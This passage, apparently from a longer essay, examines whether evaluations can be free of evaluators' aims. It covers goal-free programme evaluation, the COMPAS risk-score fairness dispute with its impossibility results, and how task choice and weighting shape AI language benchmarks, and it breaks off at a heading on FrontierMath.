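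The evaluator has to come from outside the programme and needs the help of a screener. Youker and Ingraham (2014), in *Goal-Free Evaluation*, describe the screener as an impartial person, such as an administrative assistant, who checks the programme's messages and documents and removes anything that reveals the goals. Scriven compared the arrangement to a double-blind drug trial. It can't hide everything, though, because an evaluator knows without being told that the people running a programme hope for a good report.

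Next, the evaluator works out what the programme does and whom it affects by watching it, interviewing people and reading records. According to Youker and Ingraham, beginners find this stage stressful because nobody has told them what to measure. On the reading course, an evaluator might notice that pupils practise old test papers and rarely open a book, or that some have started reading to younger brothers and sisters.

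The evaluator also has to decide whether the programme caused these changes, which is often difficult. *What, How, and Why?* (Youker, 2019) compared twelve cases of goal-free evaluation. In eleven of them, the evaluators started work during or after the programme and had no randomly assigned comparison group. The pupils who read to their siblings may have done so without the programme. Many goal-based evaluations have the same weakness, but a goal-free evaluator looks for effects that nobody predicted, which are less likely to have been measured beforehand.

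In Scriven's version, the evaluator then compares the effects with the needs of the people affected. His *Key Evaluation Checklist* (2004) separates performance needs, such as a short-sighted child's need to see the blackboard, from treatment needs, such as the child's need for glasses. It also separates needs that a programme could meet from ideals that are impossible with present resources. Pupils on the reading course may need to understand job advertisements and medicine labels. If they pass the test but still can't understand a label, the course has not met that need.

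Finally, the evaluator judges how good or bad the effects are. Youker gives the example of Alcoholics Anonymous, where a member may meet someone who helps him find a job, or someone who becomes his new drinking partner. An evaluator can record both effects without knowing the group's goals, but can't call one a benefit and the other a harm without some view of what is good for its members.

### Scriven's logic of evaluation

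Scriven rejected the value-free ideal, although "goal-free" sounds like "value-free". He thought evaluators should conclude that programmes are good or bad, and that these conclusions can be objective.

*Who Needs Goals?* (Youker, Zielinski and colleagues, 2016) uses a common account of how evaluators reach such conclusions. Evaluators choose criteria, set standards for each one, measure the programme's performance, and combine the results, a step called synthesis. For Scriven, the criteria come from knowledge of what makes a good thing of its kind. A good apple has no worms or bruises, although this is not part of the definition of an apple. Someone evaluating a clinic has to know what equipment a clinic needs, which changes as medicine advances, but doesn't have to know what its founders intended.

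A standard sets how much of a quality is enough, such as the mark that earns an A. Scriven calls an absolute minimum a "bar". If a job requires fluent Spanish, for example, a candidate who falls below that bar is rejected, however good the rest of the application is. For qualities without a bar, strength in one can make up for weakness in another, so the evaluator has to decide how much weight to give each.

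Scriven's example is a college that values teaching more than research or service. Suppose one candidate scores 9 for teaching, 5 for research and 6 for service, and another scores 6, 9 and 7.

| Weight of teaching | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Same as research or service | 20 | 22 |
| One and a half times as much | 24.5 | 25 |
| Twice as much | 29 | 28 |

The first candidate gets the job only if teaching counts twice as much. A minimum score of 6 for research would rule that candidate out whatever the weights. Scriven admits it is "extremely difficult" to show that one set of weights is correct.

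Scriven nevertheless defends the objectivity of evaluative conclusions in general. He argues that some facts imply value judgements. For example, if Jones promised to repay Smith, Jones ought to repay him. Science depends on value judgements too, since astronomy differs from astrology mainly in the quality of its data and reasoning. Everyone has biases, but he thinks that a group of experts with varied political and ethical views can still reach conclusions that we have good reason to call objective.

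The comparison with astronomy is a good answer to the claim that no value judgement can be objective. It does little to support the value judgements in a social programme, because defenders of the value-free ideal already accept judgements about the quality of evidence. Astronomers' standards can't settle whether a school should give more weight to its pupils' wages or their happiness. MacDonald (1974), in *Evaluation and the Control of Education*, also doubted the argument that objective evidence and peer scrutiny guarantee an evaluator's judgement, and thought that evaluation was not value-free and that its techniques were "alarmingly defective". Scriven could agree that evaluation involves values, since he thinks that some values are better justified than others.

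### Do needs just replace one set of goals with another?

Marvin Alkin, another evaluation theorist, objected in 1972 that goal-free evaluation isn't really free of goals. In a passage that Patton quotes, he argues that the evaluator ignores the programme's specific objectives but can choose wider goals instead. The evaluation then serves a different audience, such as national policy-makers, and Alkin asks whether that audience should have priority.

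Youker and Ingraham answer with a passage by Jane Davidson, whose textbook chapter *Identifying evaluative criteria* (2004) derives criteria from an assessment of needs. Davidson says that a competent evaluator uses valid and defensible sources of value, and that only an incompetent one would apply personal preferences. She adds that the preferences of programme staff are not much better than the evaluator's own. Scriven's checklist names sixteen possible sources of value, including the law, ethics and professional standards, and puts needs first.

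This is a good reply to the charge that evaluators just follow their own tastes. Whether glasses would let a child see the blackboard is a matter of fact, even for an evaluator who dislikes glasses. People with very different aims can also share needs. An aspiring plumber and an aspiring priest both need to read, so an evaluator who finds that a course teaches people to read isn't favouring either ambition.

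The reply is weaker when needs conflict. A job-training course may raise parents' wages but leave them less time with their children. An evaluator can measure both effects, but cannot measure how much extra pay makes up for a lost evening. Scriven recommends a profile, which grades the programme separately on each criterion and so avoids weighting one against another. If somebody needs a single winner, Scriven would usually take the weights from the people who use the programme. The verdict then depends on somebody's aims again, though they are now the aims of the people affected.

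Even choosing whose needs to put first involves a value judgement. Scriven holds that the consumer's point of view must come first, for ethical and increasingly for political reasons, and in his checklist he describes the obligations to programme staff as much weaker. Many people would agree, but a taxpayer who funds the reading course might want value for money to count for more.

Evaluators also need some idea of what matters before they can decide what to observe. Scriven once argued that telling an evaluator a few goals hardly helps, because an evaluator looking for side effects still has to choose among "thousands of possibly relevant variables". If so, evaluators' own values can greatly influence which variables they choose.

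Some supporters of the method have dropped needs altogether. Youker follows the evaluation scholar Evert Vedung in treating needs assessment as unnecessary. Alkin's objection is harder to answer in this version, because Youker's procedure still ends with a judgement of how positive or negative the effects are, and it is unclear what makes them positive if they don't have to meet a need. In his first goal-free evaluation, which Scriven supervised in 2005, Youker reported the needs that the organisation's actions suggested it was trying to address, which sound a lot like its goals.

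### How often evaluators use it

Goal-free evaluation is rare. Youker and Ingraham list thirteen examples published between 1972 and 2009. Youker, who studied under Scriven and supports goal-free evaluation, counts dozens of known practitioners since the early 1970s but says most evaluators think of the method as rhetoric or as a reminder to set good goals.

A goal-free evaluation of a Michigan summer school found several important benefits unrelated to any stated goal. Another, of a consortium for new farmers, found an effect that nobody had listed as a goal but that justified continuing the programme. Scriven wrote in 1991 that every pure goal-free evaluation he knew of that followed a goal-based one had found substantial new side effects in the programme. His claim is encouraging but weak evidence, since he invented the method and a second evaluation of any kind might find something new.

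Evaluators seldom use the method on its own. In eleven of the twelve cases that Youker compared, it supplemented a goal-based evaluation, as Scriven intended. Patton calls the method only partially goal-free because an internal evaluator still keeps track of the goals. Only six of the twelve cases involved hiding the goals from the evaluators. In five others, the evaluators didn't ask about the goals, an approach Youker calls "goal-dismissive". *Consumer Reports* is closer to this approach, since its testers don't avoid advertisements. The twelve cases are not a representative sample, and four of them are general methods from international development whose users didn't describe them as goal-free.

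Youker and colleagues compared goal-based and goal-free evaluation. Occupational therapy students had trained the staff of a summer camp for people with disabilities in a one-day course on skills such as feeding and dressing. Thirteen graduate students, randomly split into two teams, evaluated the course, and only one team knew the course's goals. The 30 trainers then rated both reports from −3 to 3 on 25 scales, such as useless to useful. The goal-free report averaged 2.00 and the goal-based report 1.91, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a discussion a week later, 14 of the 26 trainers who took part preferred the goal-based report and nine preferred the goal-free one.

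The two reports reached similar conclusions, but the teams had chosen different criteria. Only the goal-based team included safety. The goal-free team included flexibility, and one trainer was pleased that its report gave them credit for coping with something unexpected on the day. Another trainer complained that the goal-free report dwelt on minor details because its writers didn't know what the course was meant to emphasise.

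One pair of student reports isn't enough to show which method is better. The trainers were also an odd choice of judges, since the experiment hid their goals from one of the teams. The researchers didn't ask the camp staff or the campers which report was more useful, although Scriven's method puts the needs of such people first.

### When nobody knows the goals

Youker and Ingraham note that product testers have an easier job than evaluators of social programmes, because testers can judge a toothbrush by what it is designed to do. They can ignore what a particular manufacturer hoped to achieve and still know that toothbrushes are for cleaning teeth. People agree much less about what a neighbourhood-renewal programme is for.

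Sometimes evaluators have to work without knowing a programme's goals. In 2005, anonymous donors promised to pay up to the full cost of tuition at Michigan's colleges and universities for graduates of Kalamazoo's public high schools, but refused to state their goals. Most residents called the scheme an education programme, while others wondered whether its real purpose was to revive the local economy. Youker and Ingraham describe every evaluation of the scheme as goal-free by default.

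An evaluator could count how many more students finish college and how many families move to the city without knowing what the donors wanted. But if graduation rates and rents both rise, students and landlords benefit while tenants are hurt. To say whether the scheme is good for Kalamazoo, the evaluator has to decide how much each group's gains and losses matter, even without knowing the donors' goals. Goal-free evaluation can therefore make a verdict independent of the aims of a programme's makers, but the evaluator still needs a standard of value from somewhere else.

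## COMPAS: one set of data, two incompatible standards of fairness

An evaluator's choice of standard matters more when reasonable standards lead to different verdicts, as they did in a 2016 dispute over a computer program called COMPAS. The two sides examined records of the same defendants and agreed on most of the figures, but one concluded that the program was biased against black people and the other that it wasn't. Within months, researchers proved that such a program can hardly ever meet both sides' standards.

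COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its questionnaire includes questions on previous arrests, employment, housing and drug use, but not race. Scores of 1 to 4 are labelled low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Many American states and counties use COMPAS to help decide on bail, sentences and parole.

### ProPublica's figures and Northpointe's answer

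The news organisation ProPublica made a public-records request for the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. According to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters kept the people scored before trial, matched them to court records by name and date of birth, and checked who was arrested for a new offence within two years. They counted medium and high scores as "higher risk", because Northpointe's guide said that both attract more interest from supervision agencies than low scores. They had two years of records for 7,214 defendants, of whom 3,696 were black and 2,454 white.

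| Rate | Definition | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (p) | Share of the group who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Share of non-reoffenders rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | Share of reoffenders rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of people rated higher risk who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

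ProPublica stressed the error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS was almost twice as likely to give a higher-risk rating to a black defendant as to a white one. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) found that the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for black non-reoffenders as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, criminal record and the seriousness of the charge.

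Northpointe replied that COMPAS predicted equally well for both groups. Defendants rated higher-risk had roughly a 60% chance of being arrested again, whatever their race. ProPublica accepted this figure but pointed out that the wrong predictions, the other 40%, fell more heavily on black defendants. Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp reanalysed ProPublica's data and found no predictive bias by race, according to CJI, the research institute where Bechtel worked. They checked calibration, a related property that holds when people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in each group. Four academics writing in The Washington Post (2016) thought the disagreement came down to "a subtle ethical question" about what fairness means.

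The figures should be read with some caution. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found an important error in how ProPublica put together its two-year samples. Both sides also counted arrests, not crimes. Chouldechova notes that American police clear only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some of the "non-reoffenders" probably did reoffend. If police are more likely to catch offenders of one race, all four rates could be misleading. But the conflict between the two standards doesn't depend on these numbers.

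### Why the standards conflict

The conflict follows from simple arithmetic. In a group of N people with base rate p, pN people reoffend. The program correctly flags a share 1 − FNR of them, which makes pN(1 − FNR) true positives. PPV is the share of flagged people who are true positives, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true one. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives Chouldechova's identity:

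$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\times(1-\mathrm{FNR})$$

Suppose a program assesses two groups of 1,000 people, and 50% of the first group and 30% of the second reoffend. In both groups, 70% of the people it labels high risk reoffend (a PPV of 0.7), and it fails to label 30% of those who reoffend (an FNR of 0.3).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
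| Reoffenders flagged | 350 | 210 |
| All people flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 150 | 90 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 12.9% |

This can happen even if the program treats members of group A no more harshly than others. Group A has more reoffenders, so the program flags more people in that group and makes more mistakes among a smaller number of non-reoffenders.

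A designer can make the false positive rates equal, but then the groups will differ in PPV or in the share of reoffenders missed. With PPV still at 0.7, lowering group A's false positive rate to 12.9% means missing 70% of its reoffenders instead of 30%. Raising group B's false positive rate to 30% makes the error rates equal, but a flag is then right 70% of the time in group A and only 50% of the time in group B. Chouldechova found that COMPAS would also have to miss about 70% of black reoffenders to equalise the false positive rates at the same PPV. Some critics thought ProPublica should have counted only high scores as risky, but Chouldechova found large gaps in the error rates at that cut-off too.

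Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores that express a probability. They required calibration within each group, so that, for example, 40% of the people with a score of 40% reoffend. They also required both groups to have the same average score among reoffenders and the same average score among non-reoffenders. A score can meet all these conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate.

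Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, p, so if non-reoffenders average x and reoffenders average y, then (1 − p)x + py = p. For a base rate of 50% this means x = 1 − y, and for a base rate of 30% it means x = 3/7 × (1 − y). The same x and y can satisfy both equations only if y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all the conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Their results apply to a judge's estimates as much as to a computer's.

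### Whom each error harms

ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* presented the new research as a far-reaching critique of risk scores. A defender of Northpointe could cite the same research as an excuse, since it shows that a score equally predictive for both groups was bound to have unequal error rates. The mathematics proves that the standards conflict but doesn't establish which one to use, and Kleinberg and colleagues say that they aren't recommending how to resolve this.

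To choose between the standards, a court has to decide which errors matter most, and that depends on how it uses the score. Suppose a higher-risk rating means a year in jail and a low-risk rating means release. At ProPublica's error rates, black defendants who weren't going to reoffend would spend about eleven weeks longer in jail, on average, than white defendants who weren't going to reoffend. Suppose instead that a higher-risk rating means a place on a job-training programme. False positives would then benefit black defendants, and white reoffenders would have the stronger complaint, because 48% of them would be rated low-risk and miss out on the training. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* draws the same contrast between jail and beneficial services.

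The appropriate standard depends on how a score is used. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most in a screening test that leads to further review, while a doctor reading a clinical score mainly needs it to be calibrated. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) compare choosing a standard without such context to asking a statistician whether a false positive or a false negative is worse.

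The COMPAS tests therefore had considerable independence of result, since opponents with different aims computed much the same rates from the same records. Independence of design is harder to claim for a verdict of "fair" or "biased". If someone prefers equal false positive rates because the county uses the score to jail people, the standard depends on the county's aim. The cut-off between low and higher risk raises a similar problem, because the best place to set it depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

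### Can evaluators avoid choosing?

Testers could publish every rate, as ProPublica did. Its tables included the predictive values on which Northpointe relied, and anyone can calculate all the disputed rates from four counts for each group. A civil-rights lawyer and a sheriff can use the same table even if they disagree about prisons. This is a good way to report evidence, but it didn't end the dispute, because both sides wanted to say whether COMPAS was biased. A county that uses such a program also has to choose one version of it, with one set of error rates.

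A list of rates can also omit a rate that somebody cares about. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends the impossibility results from particular combinations of criteria to every finite checklist. It also shows that, if base rates differ, a designer cannot remove group differences altogether and still predict the outcome. Data stripped of all information about group membership, both overall and among people with the same outcome, would contain nothing that helps to predict it.

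A more ambitious reply is that one standard of fairness is correct whatever the score is used for. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines giving each person a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads, then sending people at random to room A or room B. An algorithm reports the chance on each label and predicts heads if it is above half. The algorithm seems perfectly fair to the people in both rooms.

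Suppose each person in two rooms is given a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads, and an algorithm predicts heads whenever the label is above 50%. Room A has twelve coins labelled 75% and eight labelled 12.5%, while room B has ten labelled 60% and ten labelled 40%. If the coins land as their labels suggest, ten people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. But the false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, the false negative rates are 10% and 40%, and the PPVs are 75% and 60%. The algorithm makes more mistakes in room B because more of the coins there have labels close to 50%. Hedden considers eleven proposed criteria of fairness and finds that this example rules out all of them except calibration within groups. The argument counts against both the equal PPVs that Northpointe had defended and ProPublica's equal error rates.

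Hedden's argument is the best case for a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's aims, because it starts from what fairness is, not from what a court wants. The example shows convincingly that unequal error rates don't prove that a prediction is unfair, but it gives less support to the claim that calibration is enough. A program that gave every black defendant in Broward County a score of 51% and every white defendant 39% would be calibrated on ProPublica's figures, yet it would base every score on race alone. Hedden accepts that fairness probably requires more than calibration.

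Some philosophers doubt that fairness requires calibration. Lippert-Rasmussen points out in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that in ordinary hiring we don't take a lack of calibration to mean unfair bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two objections from 2025. Hu argues that a score calibrated for black and white people will be miscalibrated for some other grouping of the same people unless it predicts perfectly. Babic and Johnson King think fairness means caring equally about each group, and treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence of unfairness.

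Hedden also separates the fairness of a prediction from the fairness of its use, and suggests that courts might respond to injustice by using different risk thresholds for different groups. So even someone who accepts calibration as the standard for predictions has to decide who should bear the burden of the court's errors. Green's *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) traces the apparent impossibility to the habit of judging a decision procedure in isolation. Narayanan's *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025) similarly argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. Both arguments make the setting in which an institution uses the score more important, and the institution's aims are part of that setting.

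### Better predictions and different penalties

The conflict shrinks as predictions improve. If the program in the earlier example had a PPV of 0.9 and missed only 10% of reoffenders, the false positive rates would be 10% and 4.3%, a gap of about 6 percentage points instead of 17. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) proves a general version of this for scores that are calibrated over the whole population. It takes a weighted sum of two kinds of unfairness between groups, which are differences in how often people with the same score reoffend and differences in the average scores of people with the same outcome. This sum equals the score's mean squared error multiplied by the difference between one group's share of all reoffenders and its share of all non-reoffenders, so halving the error halves the sum.

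Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on the COMPAS data and found that it held closely. Many methods for making algorithms fairer reduced one kind of unfairness but increased another, and those that made predictions less accurate tended to increase the total. This is a strong argument for improving accuracy first. But COMPAS rated only about 65% of ProPublica's 7,214 defendants correctly, so its predictions were far from perfect. Elzayn and Goldin also say their identity doesn't determine which way of dividing the remaining unfairness is ethically right.

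Penn and Patty resolve the conflict in another way, by changing the base rates. In their model, people take the likely penalty into account when they decide whether to offend. An institution first equalises the error rates by randomly changing some people's ratings. It then sets each group's penalty so that both groups offend at the same rate. Equal base rates and equal error rates make the PPVs equal too, so the program meets both ProPublica's standard and Northpointe's. In some circumstances the penalties can be the same for both groups, but in general two people with the same rating may face different punishments because they belong to different groups. Penn and Patty compare this to fines that rise with income, which many people accept, but sentences that differed by race would be far harder to defend.

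## General language benchmarks and the lesson of IQ tests

The COMPAS dispute was about how to judge a single kind of prediction. A general language benchmark covers many kinds of task, so somebody has to decide which tasks to include and how to combine the results. Psychologists who test human intelligence have faced the same decisions for more than a century. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) argues from the history of IQ tests that AI benchmarks can't be neutral.

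### Intelligence as a thick concept

Their argument starts with the word "intelligence". Philosophers call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates. Calling someone open-minded describes how they respond to new evidence and also praises them for it. Health is a thick concept too, since a healthy body is in a particular physical state that is good to be in. "Intelligence", in the sense of something a person or machine can have more or less of, both describes abilities and praises them.

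People who value different abilities may therefore disagree about what belongs to intelligence. A psychologist can measure how well someone calms a quarrel or memorises a poem, but the measurements won't show whether either talent should count as intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li follow the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson in thinking that this is why experts still can't agree on a definition. The disagreement alone is weak evidence for that explanation, because biologists also disagree about what counts as a species, and "species" isn't a term of praise.

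The uses of intelligence tests are better evidence. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon designed the first one in 1905 to find schoolchildren with learning difficulties. British schools later used such tests to select pupils for longer, more academic courses, and doctors use cognitive tests to detect dementia. A task that separates the best pupils from the good ones may be useless for spotting early memory loss, so a test's purpose partly determines which abilities it should cover.

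### Spearman's g as a way out

Some psychologists have tried to avoid the problem by replacing the thick concept with a technical one. An IQ test can contain up to 15 tasks, such as defining words, solving visual puzzles and repeating a string of digits. People who do well on one task tend to do well on the others. Charles Spearman found a way to estimate a hidden factor, now known as g, that accounts for this overlap. In 2019 Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham proposed that researchers study g because its boundaries are simply a matter of "statistical observation".

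The proposal has some force. A supporter and an opponent of IQ tests can calculate the same correlations from the same scores, and neither has to think a high g is good.

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that g covers only the most general of three levels that psychologists study. The middle level consists of families of tasks, such as those that use working memory, and the lowest consists of the individual tasks. Researchers still disagree about how many families there are and what to call them. By current estimates g accounts for at most about half of the variation in IQ scores, so the lower levels matter a good deal. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li add that statistics can't explain why anyone should care about g. Its defenders point out that IQ predicts health, education and success at work, which matter because people value them.

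A defender could accept this last point and say that it concerns the reasons for studying g, not what g is. A harder problem for the defender is that somebody has to choose the tasks before anyone can calculate g. If ten tasks out of twelve used words and two used shapes, the common factor would probably reflect verbal skill more than spatial skill. Ian Deary, a psychologist who studies intelligence, notes that researchers have long worried that g might vary from one set of tasks to another. If very different sets all produced the same g, a test of ability at the most general level could largely be specified without reference to the testers' aims. But g still wouldn't determine which particular abilities a school or a hospital should test.

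### SuperGLUE and HELM

SuperGLUE, a 2019 benchmark, was meant to be a simple measure of progress towards "general-purpose language understanding" in English. It has eight tasks, and a model's overall score is the average of its scores on them.

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) followed in 2022. It applies several metrics to "scenarios" chosen to represent socially important uses of language models. Unlike SuperGLUE, it includes the task of detecting toxic language. The paper describes tasks and metrics as "complex and contested social constructs". It aims to show the trade-offs between accuracy and other goals, and it lists what the benchmark leaves out so that its makers or others can add it later. It also accepts that a single score is sometimes useful for simplifying a decision.

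SuperGLUE and HELM both required choosing tasks, but HELM explains which values guided the choice. SuperGLUE's stated purpose mentions no particular user, though its design may still depend on its makers' aims.

Deborah Raji and colleagues argued in 2021 that no benchmark could be suitable for evaluating AI in every context, and that trying to build one was unhelpful. They thought the makers of benchmarks such as SuperGLUE had picked tasks largely for convenience, with little connection to what experts know about language. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li conclude that because nobody can test everything, the choice of tasks has to depend on which kinds of AI we think are worth having.

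That conclusion is a little too quick, because a tester could choose tasks for convenience, which isn't an ethical value, or draw them at random from, say, all the requests that people sent to a chatbot last month. But convenience doesn't justify the choice of tasks, just as tossing a coin didn't justify the choice of reference machine in Legg and Hutter's measure. The random sample has a better justification, because it shows how well a model handles typical requests. However, it counts a request for a limerick as much as a question about a dangerous dose of medicine, and someone has to decide whether that is acceptable.

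### How weights choose the winner

Suppose two models take a benchmark with two tasks, answering questions about a text and detecting abusive comments.

| Model | Questions about a text | Abusive comments | Average with equal weights | Average if the second task counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 70 | 63.3 |
| B | 60 | 75 | 67.5 | 70 |

Model A wins with equal weights, but model B wins once detecting abuse has more than about 55% of the weight. A company that moderates an online forum would have good reason to prefer B, while a company that answers questions about contracts would prefer A.

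With equal weights, the result also depends on how the tester divides up the tasks. If the tester split abuse detection into separate tasks for insults and threats, and each model scored the same on both as it did on the original task, B would win the plain average.

However, a third model, C, that scored 92 and 80 would beat A and B whatever the weights, as long as neither task counted negatively. The forum and the contracts company could then agree on the best model without agreeing on what matters. This is the closest a ranking over several tasks comes to being independent of aims, but C's lead holds only for the tasks and metrics in the benchmark. C might do badly on a task that the tester left out, and the no-free-lunch results rule out a model that wins on every possible task.

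Perhaps a tester could avoid weights by ignoring the scores and using only the order in which the models finish on each task. A theorem about voting, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in the early 1950s, shows the limits of this idea. Each task plays the part of a voter who ranks the models. A good rule for combining the rankings should meet three conditions:

- If one model beats another on every task, it should also beat it overall.
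- The overall order of two models should depend only on how those two compare on each task, not on how a third model does.
- No single task should settle the overall order by itself, whatever happens on the others.

Arrow proved that, with three or more models, no rule can meet all three conditions and still produce a consistent ranking for every possible set of results. Majority rule fails because it can produce a cycle. If the order is A, B, C on one task, B, C, A on another and C, A, B on a third, then A beats B on two of the three tasks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two.

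Averaging each model's position avoids circles but breaks the second condition. Suppose A beats B on three tasks out of five. A's average position is 1.4 and B's is 1.6, so A leads. A new model then joins the leaderboard. It comes last on the three tasks that A won and finishes between B and A on the other two. A's average position falls to 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B takes the lead, although neither A's nor B's answers have changed.

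Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to averages of scores, because these take account of how far apart the models are. But an average assumes that ten points on one task are worth ten points on another, so the tester is still choosing weights. The theorem shows that switching from scores to rankings replaces this choice with another, which is the choice of which condition to give up, though it doesn't prove that every ranking serves somebody's aims.

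### Validity and entrenchment

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li find values in two other parts of a benchmark. One is the evidence that a score measures what it is supposed to. Psychologists can check whether IQ predicts school results, income or health, but they have to decide which matters most. Similarly, the designer of a toxicity test has to decide whether it should match the judgements of people in one country or several. Many AI researchers test a model only on examples held back from the same collection as its training data. This shows that the model can handle similar examples, but not whether it would work elsewhere.

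The other is path dependence, in which early choices become hard to reverse. If schools give more resources to children with high IQ scores, those children may do better later partly because of the resources, and the test will seem to predict success better than it does. Benchmarks may similarly lead laboratories to invest in the kinds of model that score well, so that other kinds fall further behind. Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues found that seven of eight tasks in GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, involved matching sequences. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li ask whether this helped to promote transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They point out that nobody knows how well Bayesian models, which reason with explicit probabilities, would do with the same investment.

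This is a fair question, but transformers have since learned to repair software and play unfamiliar video games, so the make-up of GLUE is unlikely to be the main reason for their success. Entrenchment is also an effect of a benchmark and can happen whatever its makers wanted. The possibility of entrenchment gives makers a reason to think about values when they design a test, but it doesn't show that anyone's aims shaped the design.

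### Nagel's reply: describing without approving

Ernest Nagel gave the best-known answer to arguments from thick concepts in *The Value-Oriented Bias of Social Inquiry*, first published in 1961. He accepts that many scientific terms both describe and evaluate, but argues that scientists can separate the description from the evaluation.

Nagel's main example is anaemia, in which an animal has fewer red blood cells than normal. The normal number varies with age and altitude, so a physiologist may need judgement to decide whether a particular animal is anaemic. Nagel calls this a characterizing judgement, an estimate of how far a property is present. The physiologist may also think that anaemia is bad for the animal, which is an appraising judgement. You can make the first judgement without the second, but you can't regret that an animal is anaemic unless you first judge that it is. Even physicists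 use words of this kind, as when they call a pump inefficient.

Values can influence a definition without making it harder to apply. Public Health England at first counted every death after a positive COVID-19 test as a COVID-19 death, because it wanted to avoid underestimating deaths early in the pandemic. It later switched its daily figures to deaths within 28 days of a positive test. Anyone could count the deaths that met the first definition, including people who thought it too cautious.

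A defender of SuperGLUE could use Nagel's distinction in the same way. "This model understands language better than that one" sounds like praise, but it is a statement of fact if understanding language means having a high average on the benchmark's eight tasks.

### Alexandrova's answer: who chooses the definition?

In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova replies that if-then statements only move the value judgement elsewhere. The paper calls a claim about causes or correlations "mixed" if the definition of at least one of its terms depends on a value judgement. "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being" is a mixed claim. Some psychologists measure well-being by the balance of pleasant and unpleasant emotions, others by how satisfied people say they are with their lives, and others by whether people are flourishing, for example by having a sense of achievement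 and good relationships. A researcher can write "if well-being is life satisfaction, then long commutes are associated with less of it", but still has to choose which definition of well-being to study.

Alexandrova considers three ways for Nagel's followers to make this choice without relying on scientists' values. Scientists could use the definition accepted in the community they study, but people in one community disagree. They could study every definition, but there are too many, including knowledge of God and states of meditation. Or they could leave the choice to philosophers or elected officials. Alexandrova objects that value judgements come up throughout a study, not just at the start, and that what scientists learn in their work helps them make these judgements well. Developmental psychologists, for instance, consider attachment important to a child's well-being partly because they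 know what happens to orphans in institutions.

In *Values in science*, Peters (2020) defends Nagel. Scientists could report how many people in the community accept each definition, or choose one simply because nobody has studied it yet. Philosophers and officials who chose the definitions could ask scientists for advice, so scientists' knowledge would still be used. Alexandrova worries that scientists may fail to notice their own value judgements, or may impose a definition that the people they study have good reason to reject. Peters points out that the if-then form helps with both dangers, because a definition stated at the start of a claim is much easier to notice and dispute.

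Peters has the stronger argument about individual claims, such as the conditional findings about GPQA Diamond, because people can check them whatever their aims. Alexandrova has the stronger argument when a test has to produce one headline result, because choosing a task that nobody has tried is a good policy for a researcher but not for a company that needs to buy a model. As Alexandrova says, many of the smaller choices also come up during the work. For example, the designer of a toxicity test has to decide what to do each time two people disagree about whether a comment is offensive.

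The two sides agree about what should happen after these choices. Anderson (2004), in *Uses of Value Judgments in Science*, separates two ideas that people often conflate under the name of value-free science. Neutrality means that scientific theories neither presuppose nor support moral or political values. Impartiality means that scientists accept a theory only on the basis of evidence and qualities such as consistency and simplicity. Anderson rejects neutrality but keeps impartiality, so values may guide an inquiry but must not drive it to a conclusion fixed in advance. Feminists who believe that women should be free from violence, for example, have no reason to pretend that women already are, and if anything the belief makes them more alert to violence.

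Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li accept a similar limit. They say that once a benchmark's designers have settled the tasks and the standards of validity, only considerations that help to find the truth should affect the results. So even these critics of neutral benchmarks want independence of result. That independence is limited, though. Alexandrova notes that a definition rules out some findings from the start, and in the same way a benchmark with no toxicity task can't reveal that a model is bad at detecting toxicity, however honestly the tester runs it.

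### FrontierMath: who chose the tasks?

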